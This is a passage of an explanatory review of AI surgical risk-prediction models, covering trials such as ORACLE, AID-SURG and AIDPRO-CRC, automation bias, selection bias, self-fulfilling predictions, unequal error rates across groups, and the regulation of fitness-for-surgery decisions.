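Oddly, clinicians who could see a model with an AUROC of 0.91 still reached only 0.793 themselves. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a review, says that they anchored to their own predictions, but this can be at most part of the explanation, because they did move towards the model. They may have changed their ratings mostly for patients for whom it made little difference, for example by moving a healthy patient from "average" to "low". The model may also have done worse on live patients than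 in testing, as the one at UCLA did. A five-point scale also gives many patients the same rating, which lowers the AUROC.

The clinicians had never met these patients. In SNAP-2, where teams judged patients in their own care, clinicians' AUROC was 0.886. The comparison is loose because the two groups of patients differed, but it suggests that reviewers who have only the record miss something. Fritz and colleagues argue that the remote reviews closely resembled how anaesthetists prepare for a case. But each operation had already begun, so the trial could not show whether the predictions would have changed a decision about fitness for surgery.

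ORACLE was part of a larger trial, TECTONICS, which tested whether advice from the control room helped patients. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) compared 35,302 patients whose theatre teams could receive this advice with 36,625 who had usual care. In both groups, 1.8% died within 30 days, and kidney injury, respiratory failure and delirium were about equally common. Control-room staff reviewed only a third of the patients assigned to them and sent alerts for 6%, so most patients in the group could not have benefited much. The trial tested remote advice as a whole, of which a risk model was at most one part, but it shows how easily the benefit can disappear in the last two steps.

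### When the prediction is wrong

Fritz and colleagues foresaw that a falsely reassuring prediction on their display could lead reviewers to pay less attention to a patient in danger. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it, which researchers first described in aviation. Automation bias may even lead a clinician to reverse a correct decision, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, and the danger is thought to be greatest under time pressure or a heavy workload.

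To measure automation bias, researchers have to give clinicians wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

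| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right. The drop may overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The product was also imaginary, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong 12 times in 40. But the task resembles assigning an ASA class, because neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, so a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept.

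A second experiment used cases closer to Mrs Hall's. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's acute breathing failure. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians read nine written cases, first two without AI, then six with AI predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

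Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. Ordinary predictions with an explanation raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the trial. If a share *q* of a hospital's cases came with biased predictions, the gains and losses would cancel out when:

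4.4 × (1 − *q*) = 11.3 × *q*

This gives *q* = 0.28. On these figures, a model could mislead clinicians on a quarter of patients and still improve their average accuracy. If the same kind of patient was always in that quarter, the average would not show the harm to them.

The explanations in this experiment were images meant to show clinicians what the model had relied on, so that they could reject its output if the reason was poor. They did not reduce the damage from the biased model. Other research on explanations is mixed. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that users thought for longer when they disagreed with a model that came with explanations, which might protect them. It also cites evidence that explanations can make a wrong answer look rigorous and harder to catch. ORACLE's display included explanations too, and they did not clearly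 improve accuracy.

Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. A more reliable model would make fewer errors, but doctors might check its suggestions less.

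These were all exercises with no patient at risk, and participants may try less hard than they would in a clinic. Some evidence does come from practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

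Whether doctors follow wrong advice probably also depends on how obvious the error is. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, researchers deliberately showed doctors extremely unsafe recommendations to find the lowest rate at which doctors would follow dangerous advice. An estimated risk of 2% that should have been 6% would be much harder to notice.

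Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a tool that is right. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating such tools, cites research that found both mistakes in the same clinical settings. This makes ORACLE's result harder to interpret, because the overall AUROC would have barely moved if its clinicians had followed the model when it was wrong and ignored it when it was right.

### AID-SURG: a model and new care together

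The best evidence that a risk model might improve outcomes comes from patients with bowel cancer, the disease Mrs Hall has. Researchers at Zealand University Hospital in Denmark built AID-SURG, a model that predicts the chance of dying within a year of planned surgery intended to cure the cancer. They developed it from national registry data on 18,403 patients, tested it on another 806, and then used it to plan care for 194 (summarised in Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*).

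The model sorts patients into four groups by predicted risk: A (below 1%), B (1% to 5%), C (5% to 15%) and D (above 15%). Each group has its own care bundle, a fixed set of measures before, during and after surgery, including physical training and help with nutrition. The bundles become more intensive as the risk rises. If the model put Mrs Hall's one-year risk at 12%, she would be in group C.

| | Standard care | Model and care bundles | Relative fall |
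|---|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% | 32% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% | 36% |

Readmissions fell too, by 35%, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence*. The university reports that the sickest patients seemed to benefit most and that the approach might free up about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

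According to its account, the team tested the tool on 1,000 patients, but that total combines the 806 and the 194, and only the 194 had their care planned with the model. About 37 of the 194 had a severe complication, compared with about 54 expected at the old rate. Assuming that the 806 were also the standard-care group, a simple 95% confidence interval for the fall in severe complications runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the interval does not show what caused it.

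The model can only help staff choose which patients get which bundle, and any treatment for anaemia or weak legs comes from the bundle itself. AID-SURG could not measure the model's contribution because it had no comparison group in which surgeons assigned the same bundles using their own judgement.

| | Old standard care | New care bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon judges the risk | Observed, before the change | Not observed |
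| Model estimates the risk | Not observed | Observed, after the change |

Comparing the two observed groups mixes the effect of the model with that of the bundles. If surgeons would have sorted patients just as well without the model, all of the combined effect came from the bundles. The comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as better surgical technique, new staff or healthier patients. Statistical adjustment can account for some differences between patients, but it cannot supply the missing group. Nikitaras and colleagues also conclude that the study cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the treatment. The study's design does not support the university's headline, which credits "help from artificial intelligence".

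A later simulation gives some idea of whether surgeons would have sorted patients differently. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues gave the records of 24 past patients to cancer teams at four hospitals. None of the teams had used such a model in their regular meetings. Each team discussed every patient once and chose a risk group, and in half of the discussions it could see the group the model had chosen.

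In 77 of the 96 published decisions, the teams chose the same group as the model. Most of the disagreements concerned sicker patients. The teams departed from the model in 15 of 64 decisions about patients it placed in groups C and D, but in only 4 of 32 about the rest. For most patients, then, the model would have led to the same bundle as the team's own judgement, which limits how much of the fall in complications it could explain.

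The teams also did not simply defer to the model. They disagreed with it in 12 of the 48 decisions where they could see the group it had assigned and in 7 of the 48 where they could not. These numbers are too small to show that seeing the model's output made teams more likely to disagree, but the teams behaved differently from the radiologists reading mammograms. Several specialists discussed each case while a researcher watched, which may have kept them from deferring. In interviews, they liked the prospect of more standardised care but insisted on being able to overrule the tool when they noticed something it had missed.

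A patient's risk group can leave the choice of treatment open. For one patient whom the model placed in group D, one hospital proposed removing part of the bowel if the patient was a candidate for surgery, another chose palliative care, a third suggested either, and the fourth recommended radiotherapy.

### AIDPRO-CRC: testing the model alone

The AIDPRO-CRC trial should supply the missing group. It compares the two groups in the right-hand column of the last table. Every patient gets one of the same four care packages, and the only planned difference is whether the surgeon has a model's help in choosing the package.

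The trial uses a successor to AID-SURG with the same risk thresholds. *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, an early registry entry from Zealand University Hospital, describes how the developers chose the successor's inputs. They started with about 15,000 variables from Danish health databases and cut them to roughly 100, then to the 40 that a surgeon could enter by hand, and finally to 12. The final 12 appear to include the ASA class, as SORT's inputs do.

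A surgeon enters the same data for every patient before the software assigns the patient to a group. In one group, the software displays the estimated one-year risk and suggests a package. In the other, the surgeon chooses the package. Because surgeons in both groups gather the same facts, a benefit that comes from filling in a form carefully will not be attributed to the model.

The surgeon who enters the data knows which arm each patient is in, but the patients do not. To limit bias in the write-up, the investigators plan to draft two abstracts, each assuming that a different group did better, before they learn which group is which.

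A surgeon who disagrees with the model can overrule it and put the patient in another group. The surgeon must record the override in the trial software, and staff also note it in the patient's health record and the trial's case file. If surgeons overrule the model often, the two arms will receive similar care, and the trial could miss a real benefit from the model. If they almost never overrule it, the model may be very good, or the surgeons may have stopped checking it. Comparing outcomes among patients for whom the model was overruled would help to distinguish these two explanations, although surgeons probably overrule it mainly for sicker or more unusual patients.

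A patient wrongly placed in a low-risk group has surgery sooner but misses the extra preparation, while one wrongly placed in group C or D may wait two to four weeks for unnecessary preparation. The investigators cite a review in which delays of up to seven weeks did not reduce long-term survival in stage I to III disease.

When the trial was first registered, its main aim was to show better outcomes for patients. In the latest entry, Zealand University Hospital instead expects the model to save money without making outcomes worse. The trial is planned to include 1,200 patients at seven hospitals, enough to detect a saving of 94.9 US dollars per patient. The University of Copenhagen's figure for AID-SURG is well over 20 times that. One possible reason is that much of the earlier saving came from the bundles, although 94.9 dollars is the difference the trial can detect and not a forecast.

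The calculation assumes that surgeons tend to put too many patients in high-risk groups, so a model would save money by moving some of them to lower ones. The simulation offers little support for this assumption. When teams could not see which risk group the model had chosen, they chose a higher one three times and a lower one four times.

The trial may also be too small to show that cheaper care is equally safe. If 19% of patients in each arm had severe complications, as in AID-SURG, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend more than four percentage points either way, so a rise from 19% to 22% could easily go undetected.

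Alongside the main trial, about 30 doctors will each judge 20 written cases, half of them on the AI platform, to test whether it makes their recommendations more consistent. The researchers will measure this with entropy, which in its usual form is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of doctors who choose package *i*. If they all choose the same package, *H* is 0, and if they split evenly between two, it is 1. Lower entropy would mean that patients' care depended less on which doctor they saw, but not that the care was right, since doctors who all followed the same wrong suggestion would also have an entropy of 0.

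The latest registry entry lists the trial as enrolling, with no results yet. Its named contact, Professor Ismail Gögenur, also worked on AID-SURG. Bräuner and colleagues disclose that he founded and holds shares in the company that sells MDT+, the software used in their simulation and apparently in the trial. This is a good reason for a team with no stake in the company to confirm the result.

The trial will not show that the model can decide who is fit for surgery, because a team of specialists must plan surgery for a patient before the model produces an estimate. In its statement of intended use in the early registry entry, the manufacturer says the device is "NOT intended to be used for deciding if surgery should be performed". The statement also excludes emergencies, operations not meant to cure, and other cancers.

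The restriction is statistically sound. Like the older scores, the model cannot estimate what would happen to a patient without surgery. The registry entry also warns against treating the inputs as causes. If Mrs Hall's surgeon changed the input for one condition and her risk estimate fell, treating that condition would not necessarily lower her real risk by the same amount.

Keeping the estimate out of the decision may be harder in practice. In the simulation, teams saw the model's risk group while they were still choosing a treatment, and for some patients they were weighing surgery against palliative care. A surgeon in AIDPRO-CRC who learns that Mrs Hall has a one-year risk of 20% might reasonably want to discuss with her again whether to operate. If they then called off the operation, the trial's rules would exclude her, because only patients due for curative surgery can take part. The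 main comparison could therefore miss patients whose fitness decision the model had influenced.

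## How can an AI-assisted assessment harm a patient?

An AI tool can harm a patient by making surgery look safer or more dangerous than it is. In a false clearance, the assessment misses a serious problem, and the patient has an operation that staff should have postponed, changed or prepared for differently. In a false refusal, the patient loses an operation that would have helped, or waits too long for it. Clinicians make both mistakes without software, but a model can repeat the same mistake for every patient of a certain kind.

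### Why a false refusal is harder to detect

Suppose Mrs Hall's risk estimate is far too low. Nobody books a critical care bed, and her heart fails on an ordinary ward the night after the operation. Staff see the complication and can review the assessment to find out why the estimate was too low.

Now suppose the risk estimate is far too high, and she and her surgeon choose to treat her symptoms instead of operating. She dies of the cancer a year later. Her death looks like that of a woman who was too ill for surgery. To show that the decision not to operate was a mistake, someone would have to know how she would have fared in surgery.

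The best evidence on such patients comes from emergencies. A laparotomy is an operation that opens the abdomen, for example to repair a burst bowel. Researchers call patients who need an emergency laparotomy but do not have one "NoLap" patients. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* describes a study by McIlveen and colleagues at one hospital, where 100 of the eligible patients (32%) had no operation and 63 of those 100 died within 30 days. Doctors most often recorded "poor fitness" and "not fit for surgery" as the reasons for not operating. *The false dichotomy of surgical futility in the emergency laparotomy setting*, a review, reports that the survivors had better kidney function and better results on two other blood tests when they arrived.

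The 63 deaths do not show whether the doctors were right not to operate. Surgery might have saved some of these patients and killed others sooner. A Danish hospital left only 8.3% of its eligible patients without surgery, so it might have operated on some of the patients the first hospital turned down, although the two hospitals may have counted or admitted different kinds of patient. In *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies*, a larger British study, 44% of patients had no operation and only 22% of those died within 30 days, partly because the study included people whose condition could settle without surgery.

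Measures of surgical quality have traditionally left these patients out, but Britain has started to count them. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* covers 943 patients at 91 hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, all with a suspected burst bowel or a bowel that had lost its blood supply. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which commissioned the audit, says that 27.7% of cases had no documented formal risk assessment. The standards in NELA's *2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2026) also cover scans, care of older people and end-of-life care.

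People, not software, made these decisions. An audit like this can show how refused patients fared without surgery, but not how they would have fared with it.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 patients

Two rates measure how well a tool avoids each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags as high-risk. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag.

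Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, give realistic values for sensitivity and specificity. They built machine-learning models from operations on American veterans in 2013, using inputs like those of the ACS NSQIP calculator. Their model for death within 30 days flagged patients with a predicted risk above 3.8%, with a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 77.5%.

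The table applies those two rates to 1,000 patients, first with a death rate of 1%, close to the veterans' rate, and then with a death rate of 8.1%. NELA's *Year 10 Report Launch* (2025) gives 8.1% as the 30-day death rate after emergency laparotomy in England and Wales.

| Per 1,000 patients | Death rate 1% | Death rate 8.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die, flagged | 8 | 66 |
| Patients who die, missed | 2 | 15 |
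| Survivors flagged (false alarms) | 223 | 207 |
| Survivors left unflagged | 767 | 712 |

At the lower rate, the tool flags almost 30 patients for each of them who dies, and about 1 in 400 unflagged patients die. At the higher rate, it flags about four patients for each who dies, but about 1 in 50 unflagged patients die. A clinician who has learned to trust a "low-risk" label in a clinic for planned surgery could therefore trust it too much in an emergency.

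The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in both groups, which they rarely do. With the cut-off fixed at 3.8%, the model would probably flag most emergency patients, so it would miss fewer deaths and raise more false alarms than the table shows.

A missed patient is harmed only if the low estimate changes her care, for example because nobody examines her heart. Likewise, most false alarms lead to an extra test or a few weeks' delay. They become false refusals if surgeons refuse to operate because of the flag. If surgeons refused all 273 flagged patients in the emergency column, they would turn away 207 people who would have survived the operation.

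Refusing to operate would not necessarily have been right for the other 66 either, because a patient with a burst bowel may be even more likely to die without surgery.

### Missing and outdated records

A model can treat a patient who has not had a test like one with a normal result. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), found this in records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. Blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, was recorded as zero when staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk of death for these patients, which suggests that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

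A model can predict well from missing tests as long as they are missing because a doctor saw no need for them. Suppose Mrs Hall had her blood tests at another hospital, which does not share results with this one. The model would then give her the lower risk of a patient who had looked too well to need testing. GPT-4o made a similar error in Taiwan, where it rated many more patients as healthy when it lacked their insurance records.

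Old information can make a patient seem healthier or sicker than she is. A heart scan from three years ago might show a normal ejection fraction that Mrs Hall no longer has, which could lead to a false clearance. Or her record might still list severe heart failure from a hospital stay before her medicines took effect, and a model that relied on this entry could contribute to a false refusal.

Elmaleh, Guessous and Delvaux (2026) warn in *Precision perioperative AI* that models that read free text are especially vulnerable to a hospital's documentation habits. A model developed at a hospital where nurses write "frail" might overlook the same condition at a hospital where they write "needs help with washing and dressing".

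### A new hospital or a change in practice

SORT ranked patients well in New Zealand but gave the wrong risk percentages, and the same can happen to any model used outside the setting where it was developed. One reason is that death rates depend on the hospital as well as the patients. Suppose a model is trained at a large hospital where a critical care team can reach a deteriorating patient within minutes, day or night. At a small hospital without such a team, more patients with the same predicted risk will die, and the model will classify some patients as fit for surgery there who should have gone elsewhere.

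A model can perform worse at a new site for reasons other than the change of hospital. In *Beyond static risk scores*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one American database and tested it on another. Its AUROC for death fell from 0.918 to 0.866. But the first database recorded deaths within 30 days and the second recorded outcomes during the hospital stay, so the researchers do not attribute the fall to the change of hospital alone.

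Practice also changes over time within a hospital. When care improves, an old model's risk estimates become too high, as SORT's did, and the likely harm is that patients are wrongly refused surgery.

Davis and colleagues followed their models for ten years, through more than 1.5 million operations at veterans' hospitals across the United States. Without updates, the models for death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission all became less accurate and less well calibrated. The team also tested versions that were recalibrated whenever software detected drift, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Recalibration stabilised the predicted percentages for death and pneumonia but did not restore the models' accuracy in classifying patients as high-risk or low-risk.

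A hospital's mix of patients and symptoms can change suddenly, as it did in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in that period. The hospital temporarily switched the model off.

### Training only on patients whom surgeons accepted

Like the older scores, a machine-learning model is built only from data on patients whom surgeons accepted. For example, family doctors might refer 100 patients over 85 with heart failure for bowel surgery. Surgeons accept the 20 who look strongest, and one dies (5%). If the surgeons had operated on the other 80 as well, 20 of those would have died (25%).

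The training data contain only the 20 accepted patients. A model that uses a patient's age and diagnosis, but not how strong she looked to the surgeon, will therefore predict a 5% risk for the next patient of this kind. The true risk for a patient picked at random from the original 100 is 21%.

The 5% estimate is sound as long as surgeons make the same selection before anyone runs the model. It becomes dangerous if a hospital uses the model to sort referrals before a surgeon has seen them. The developers in Leeds wanted a model that could run at that point. Testing the model at a second hospital would not reveal the problem if surgeons there make a similar selection, because that hospital's data would leave out the same kind of patient.

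*Artificial intelligence for predicting 30-day mortality after emergency laparotomy*, for example, describes a model based on 8,293 operations, after which 6.5% of patients died. However well the model predicts deaths after surgery, its training data included no NoLap patients, the group about whom a surgeon may most want a second opinion.

Selection can also make an operation look more dangerous than it is. Suppose surgeons repair hernias in patients with severe liver disease only when the bowel is trapped and the patient will otherwise die. Many of these patients die anyway. Unless the model distinguishes emergency repairs from planned ones, it will associate hernia repair in liver disease with a high death rate, and its estimate could discourage a patient from having a planned repair while the operation is still fairly safe.

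Elmaleh and colleagues describe how a hospital's policies on whom to operate on or send to intensive care can become part of a model's training data, so that its predictions reflect the hospital's behaviour as well as the patients' biological risk.

### Extra care that makes a patient look safe

The best-known example is an American project from the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could identify patients with pneumonia who could safely be treated outside hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

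Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. If doctors had used the prediction to send people with asthma home, they would have removed the care that kept their death rate low.

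The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. But they could not see what else the networks had learned, and they worried about similar errors for other groups, such as pregnant women. They used logistic regression instead, because they could find the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

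Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that draws a separate graph for each input. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive treatment. The readable model had a slightly higher AUROC than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), so in this case they could see the problem without losing accuracy.

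The same thing could happen to Mrs Hall. Suppose her hospital has always sent patients with heart failure like hers to critical care after bowel surgery, where 3% of them die, and that 9% would die on an ordinary ward. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 3% risk for her, which is correct if she gets a critical care bed. If staff then use the model to decide who gets a bed, her predicted risk will fall below the usual 5% threshold and she will go to the ward, where her risk is 9%.

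Sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, may be a real example. Moser, Baty and colleagues (2022), in *In-hospital survival paradox in patients with sleep apnea*, studied Swiss hospital records that included 212,581 patients with the condition. They note that these patients tend to have more illnesses overall and longer stays, yet may be less likely to die in hospital. Moser, Baty and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep apnea is associated with reduced in-hospital mortality*, studied the same question in patients with acute heart disease.

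Sleep apnoea is clearly a danger around surgery. Patients who have it suffer more complications, according to the review *Perioperative sleep apnea*. *Obstructive Sleep Apnea and Risk of Postoperative Complications after Non-Cardiac Surgery* cites a registry of deaths and near misses in which death and brain damage were more common when patients had no breathing monitor or extra oxygen. If staff watch patients with a known diagnosis more closely, a model could learn to link the diagnosis to lower risk and suggest that a patient needs no overnight monitoring. Closer watching is only a possible explanation for the Swiss results, which come from hospital patients in general or heart patients, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

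### Predictions that help to make themselves true

A model's estimates can also change what happens to patients in a way that seems to confirm them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that using a model can harm patients even while the model stays accurate or appears to improve.

Their example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients in the last stage of cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. The hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most. Because these patients now die even sooner, the model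 separates short from long survival better than before.

In a hypothetical surgical example, 1,000 patients have a dangerous bowel condition, and half of them are frail. Of the frail patients, 30% die with surgery and 60% die without it. Among the others, 10% die with surgery. A model trained when every patient had surgery correctly predicts a 30% risk for frail patients and 10% for the rest. The hospital then decides to refuse surgery to anyone with a predicted risk above 25%.

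| | Deaths among 500 frail patients | Deaths among 500 others | All deaths | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has surgery | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.66 |
| Surgeons refuse frail patients | 300 | 50 | 350 | 0.77 |

The new policy causes 150 more deaths, and the AUROC rises because more of the deaths now occur in the group the model classified as high-risk. A hospital that monitored only its surgical results would be misled even more. Its death rate after surgery would fall from 20% to 10%, because its figures would no longer include any frail patients.

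Van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two properties separately. A model *f* is self-fulfilling if its AUROC under the new treatment policy (π*_f*) is at least as high as under the old one (π₀):

AUROC(π*_f*) ≥ AUROC(π₀)

It is harmful if some group of patients, with characteristic *x*, does worse under the new policy. If *Y* = 1 means survival, that is:

*p_f*(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) < *p*₀(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*)

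In the example, *x* is frailty, and frail patients' chance of survival falls from 70% to 40%. The first condition does not depend on how good the model was originally, so a model can perform well on past data, including data from other hospitals, and still cause this kind of harm.

A rising AUROC can also accompany a benefit. If surgeons had never operated on patients with this condition and then began operating on those with the best predicted outcomes, those patients would survive more often, which would widen the gap between them and patients with worse predictions. The AUROC can also fall because staff respond to the model's warnings and prevent some of the predicted deaths. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Interpreting the change requires knowing how the hospital treated patients before it had the model and how it uses the predictions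 now.

Calibration gives a clearer sign that something has changed. In the surgical example, the model predicts that 30% of frail patients will die, but under the new policy 60% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it only if, for every group, either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to the outcome. Perfect calibration at both times would mean that the model had not helped anyone. But poor calibration after the change can mean that patients are doing either better or worse than predicted, so someone has to check which. If the developers simply recalibrated the model in the example, it would predict 60% for frail patients, which would seem to strengthen the case for refusing them surgery.

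The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic, a fixed threshold, and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real surgeons already turn some patients down, and they do not all follow a threshold. In the researchers' simulations, the harmful pattern appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size and sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. They did not study a hospital where it had happened. The argument shows that accuracy after deployment cannot prove a model safe, but it does not show how often surgical models cause this harm.

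### Unequal errors

A tool that works well on average can make more errors for some groups than for others. Davis and colleagues compared errors by sex and race in their 2013 test data. The models did not use race as an input.

| Women compared with men | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No clear difference | 12.5 points higher |
| Readmission | 13.8 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
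| Pneumonia | 17.9 points lower | 9.3 points higher |

Among patients who developed pneumonia, the model missed about 18 more of every 100 women than of every 100 men. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1 to 34) because women had fewer than 8% of the operations that year. Women also had fewer false alarms. On these figures, if a hospital relied on the flags, women would be wrongly cleared more often than men, and men would be given unnecessary precautions more often than women.

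The model's predicted risks were not clearly less accurate for women. Women had fewer complications than men, so fewer of them crossed the cut-off used for both sexes, and a larger share of their complications occurred below it. A lower cut-off for women would catch more of these cases, but staff would then treat a man and a woman with the same predicted risk differently. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that this conflict is mathematical, because when an outcome is more common in one group, only a perfect model can be well calibrated in both groups and have equal rates of missed cases and false alarms across them.

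The differences between Black and White patients were smaller at the start. Specificity for death was 2.0 points higher for Black patients, and sensitivity did not clearly differ for any outcome. But over the next ten years, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibrating the model for the whole population improved its accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap. A hospital that checked for unequal errors only when it installed the model would have missed this later decline.

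Other surgical evidence is mixed. Ahmed discusses a study by Lucas and colleagues of 112,077 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer. The error rates of all four models for predicting readmission differed between racial groups, but by a common test of fairness the models failed only for patients recorded as "Other", a mixed group that made up less than 6% of patients and whose race may have been recorded wrongly. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, a model predicted survival after prostate removal less well for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for White patients.

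Lower accuracy in a group does not show whether the model overestimates or underestimates that group's risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, points out that a model that overestimates a group's risk will steer patients in that group away from operations that would help them. The review also says that researchers in that field rarely check calibration within groups.

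Unequal access to surgery can also bias a surgical model. Ahmed cites research that found much lower rates of hip and knee replacement among Black and Asian patients in England. Patients who never have surgery are missing from the model's training data, and those who do may be unusually ill or well for their group. The choice of outcome to predict can introduce bias too. A widely used non-surgical algorithm in the United States gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients because it predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. A surgical model that predicted days in intensive care could similarly underestimate illness in groups of patients who had been less likely to get a bed.

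There is less evidence on age, deprivation and disability. Davis and colleagues tested only race and sex. Ahmed describes a model of complications after spinal surgery that its developers designed to reduce unfairness. On a measure where 0 means equal error rates, the model still scored 0.148 between age groups and 0.094 between the sexes. Ahmed also reports that poorer patients have more complications after bowel surgery, and that surgical registries often lack the social information a model would need to account for this.

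A model's inputs can lead it to misjudge a disabled patient's risk. A man who has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury could have a healthy heart and still score very low on the Duke Activity Status Index because he cannot walk or climb stairs. A model that used the score to measure his heart and lung function would overestimate his risk, and he might not get an operation he could safely have had.

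### Documented harm

Most of these mechanisms are well understood, but there is little evidence that preoperative AI has injured patients. Ahmed concludes that direct demonstrations of harm from biased surgical models remain limited, and the review describes no individual patient injured by such a model. PEACH gave its dangerous advice about empagliflozin during a silent test, so the advice could not affect anyone's care. The sepsis model that a hospital switched off during the pandemic had produced too many alerts, but that software failure is not a documented injury.

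The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety. Few hospitals use these tools routinely, so there have been few opportunities for harm. Harm would also be hard to recognise. If a patient dies after a false clearance, the death may look like an ordinary complication, especially if nobody recorded what the software predicted or whether the anaesthetist relied on it. After a false refusal, there may be no incident to report. The patient goes home or to a hospice, and the surgical team never learns how long she might have lived with the operation.

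## What do laws and professional rules reserve for clinicians?

The main rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom keep decisions about fitness for surgery with clinicians mostly by indirect means. They specify who must evaluate the patient, who must obtain consent and who is accountable for mistakes, but they do not completely ban software from making the decision. European data protection law comes closest to a direct ban, but the restriction does not apply when a person plays a real part in the decision.

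| Rule | What it demands | Does it bar a fitness decision by AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| US Medicare condition on anaesthesia | A qualified person evaluates the patient in the 48 hours before surgery | Indirectly, and only if the patient goes on to have an anaesthetic |
| US guidance on decision support software | Software that directs a clinician's judgement counts as a medical device | No, but the product may need authorisation |
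| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | No |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| UK consent law and guidance | A doctor discusses risks and alternatives with the patient | Indirectly |
| Negligence law | Clinicians meet the standard of their profession | Indirectly, because they stay answerable |

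### The 48-hour evaluation in American hospitals

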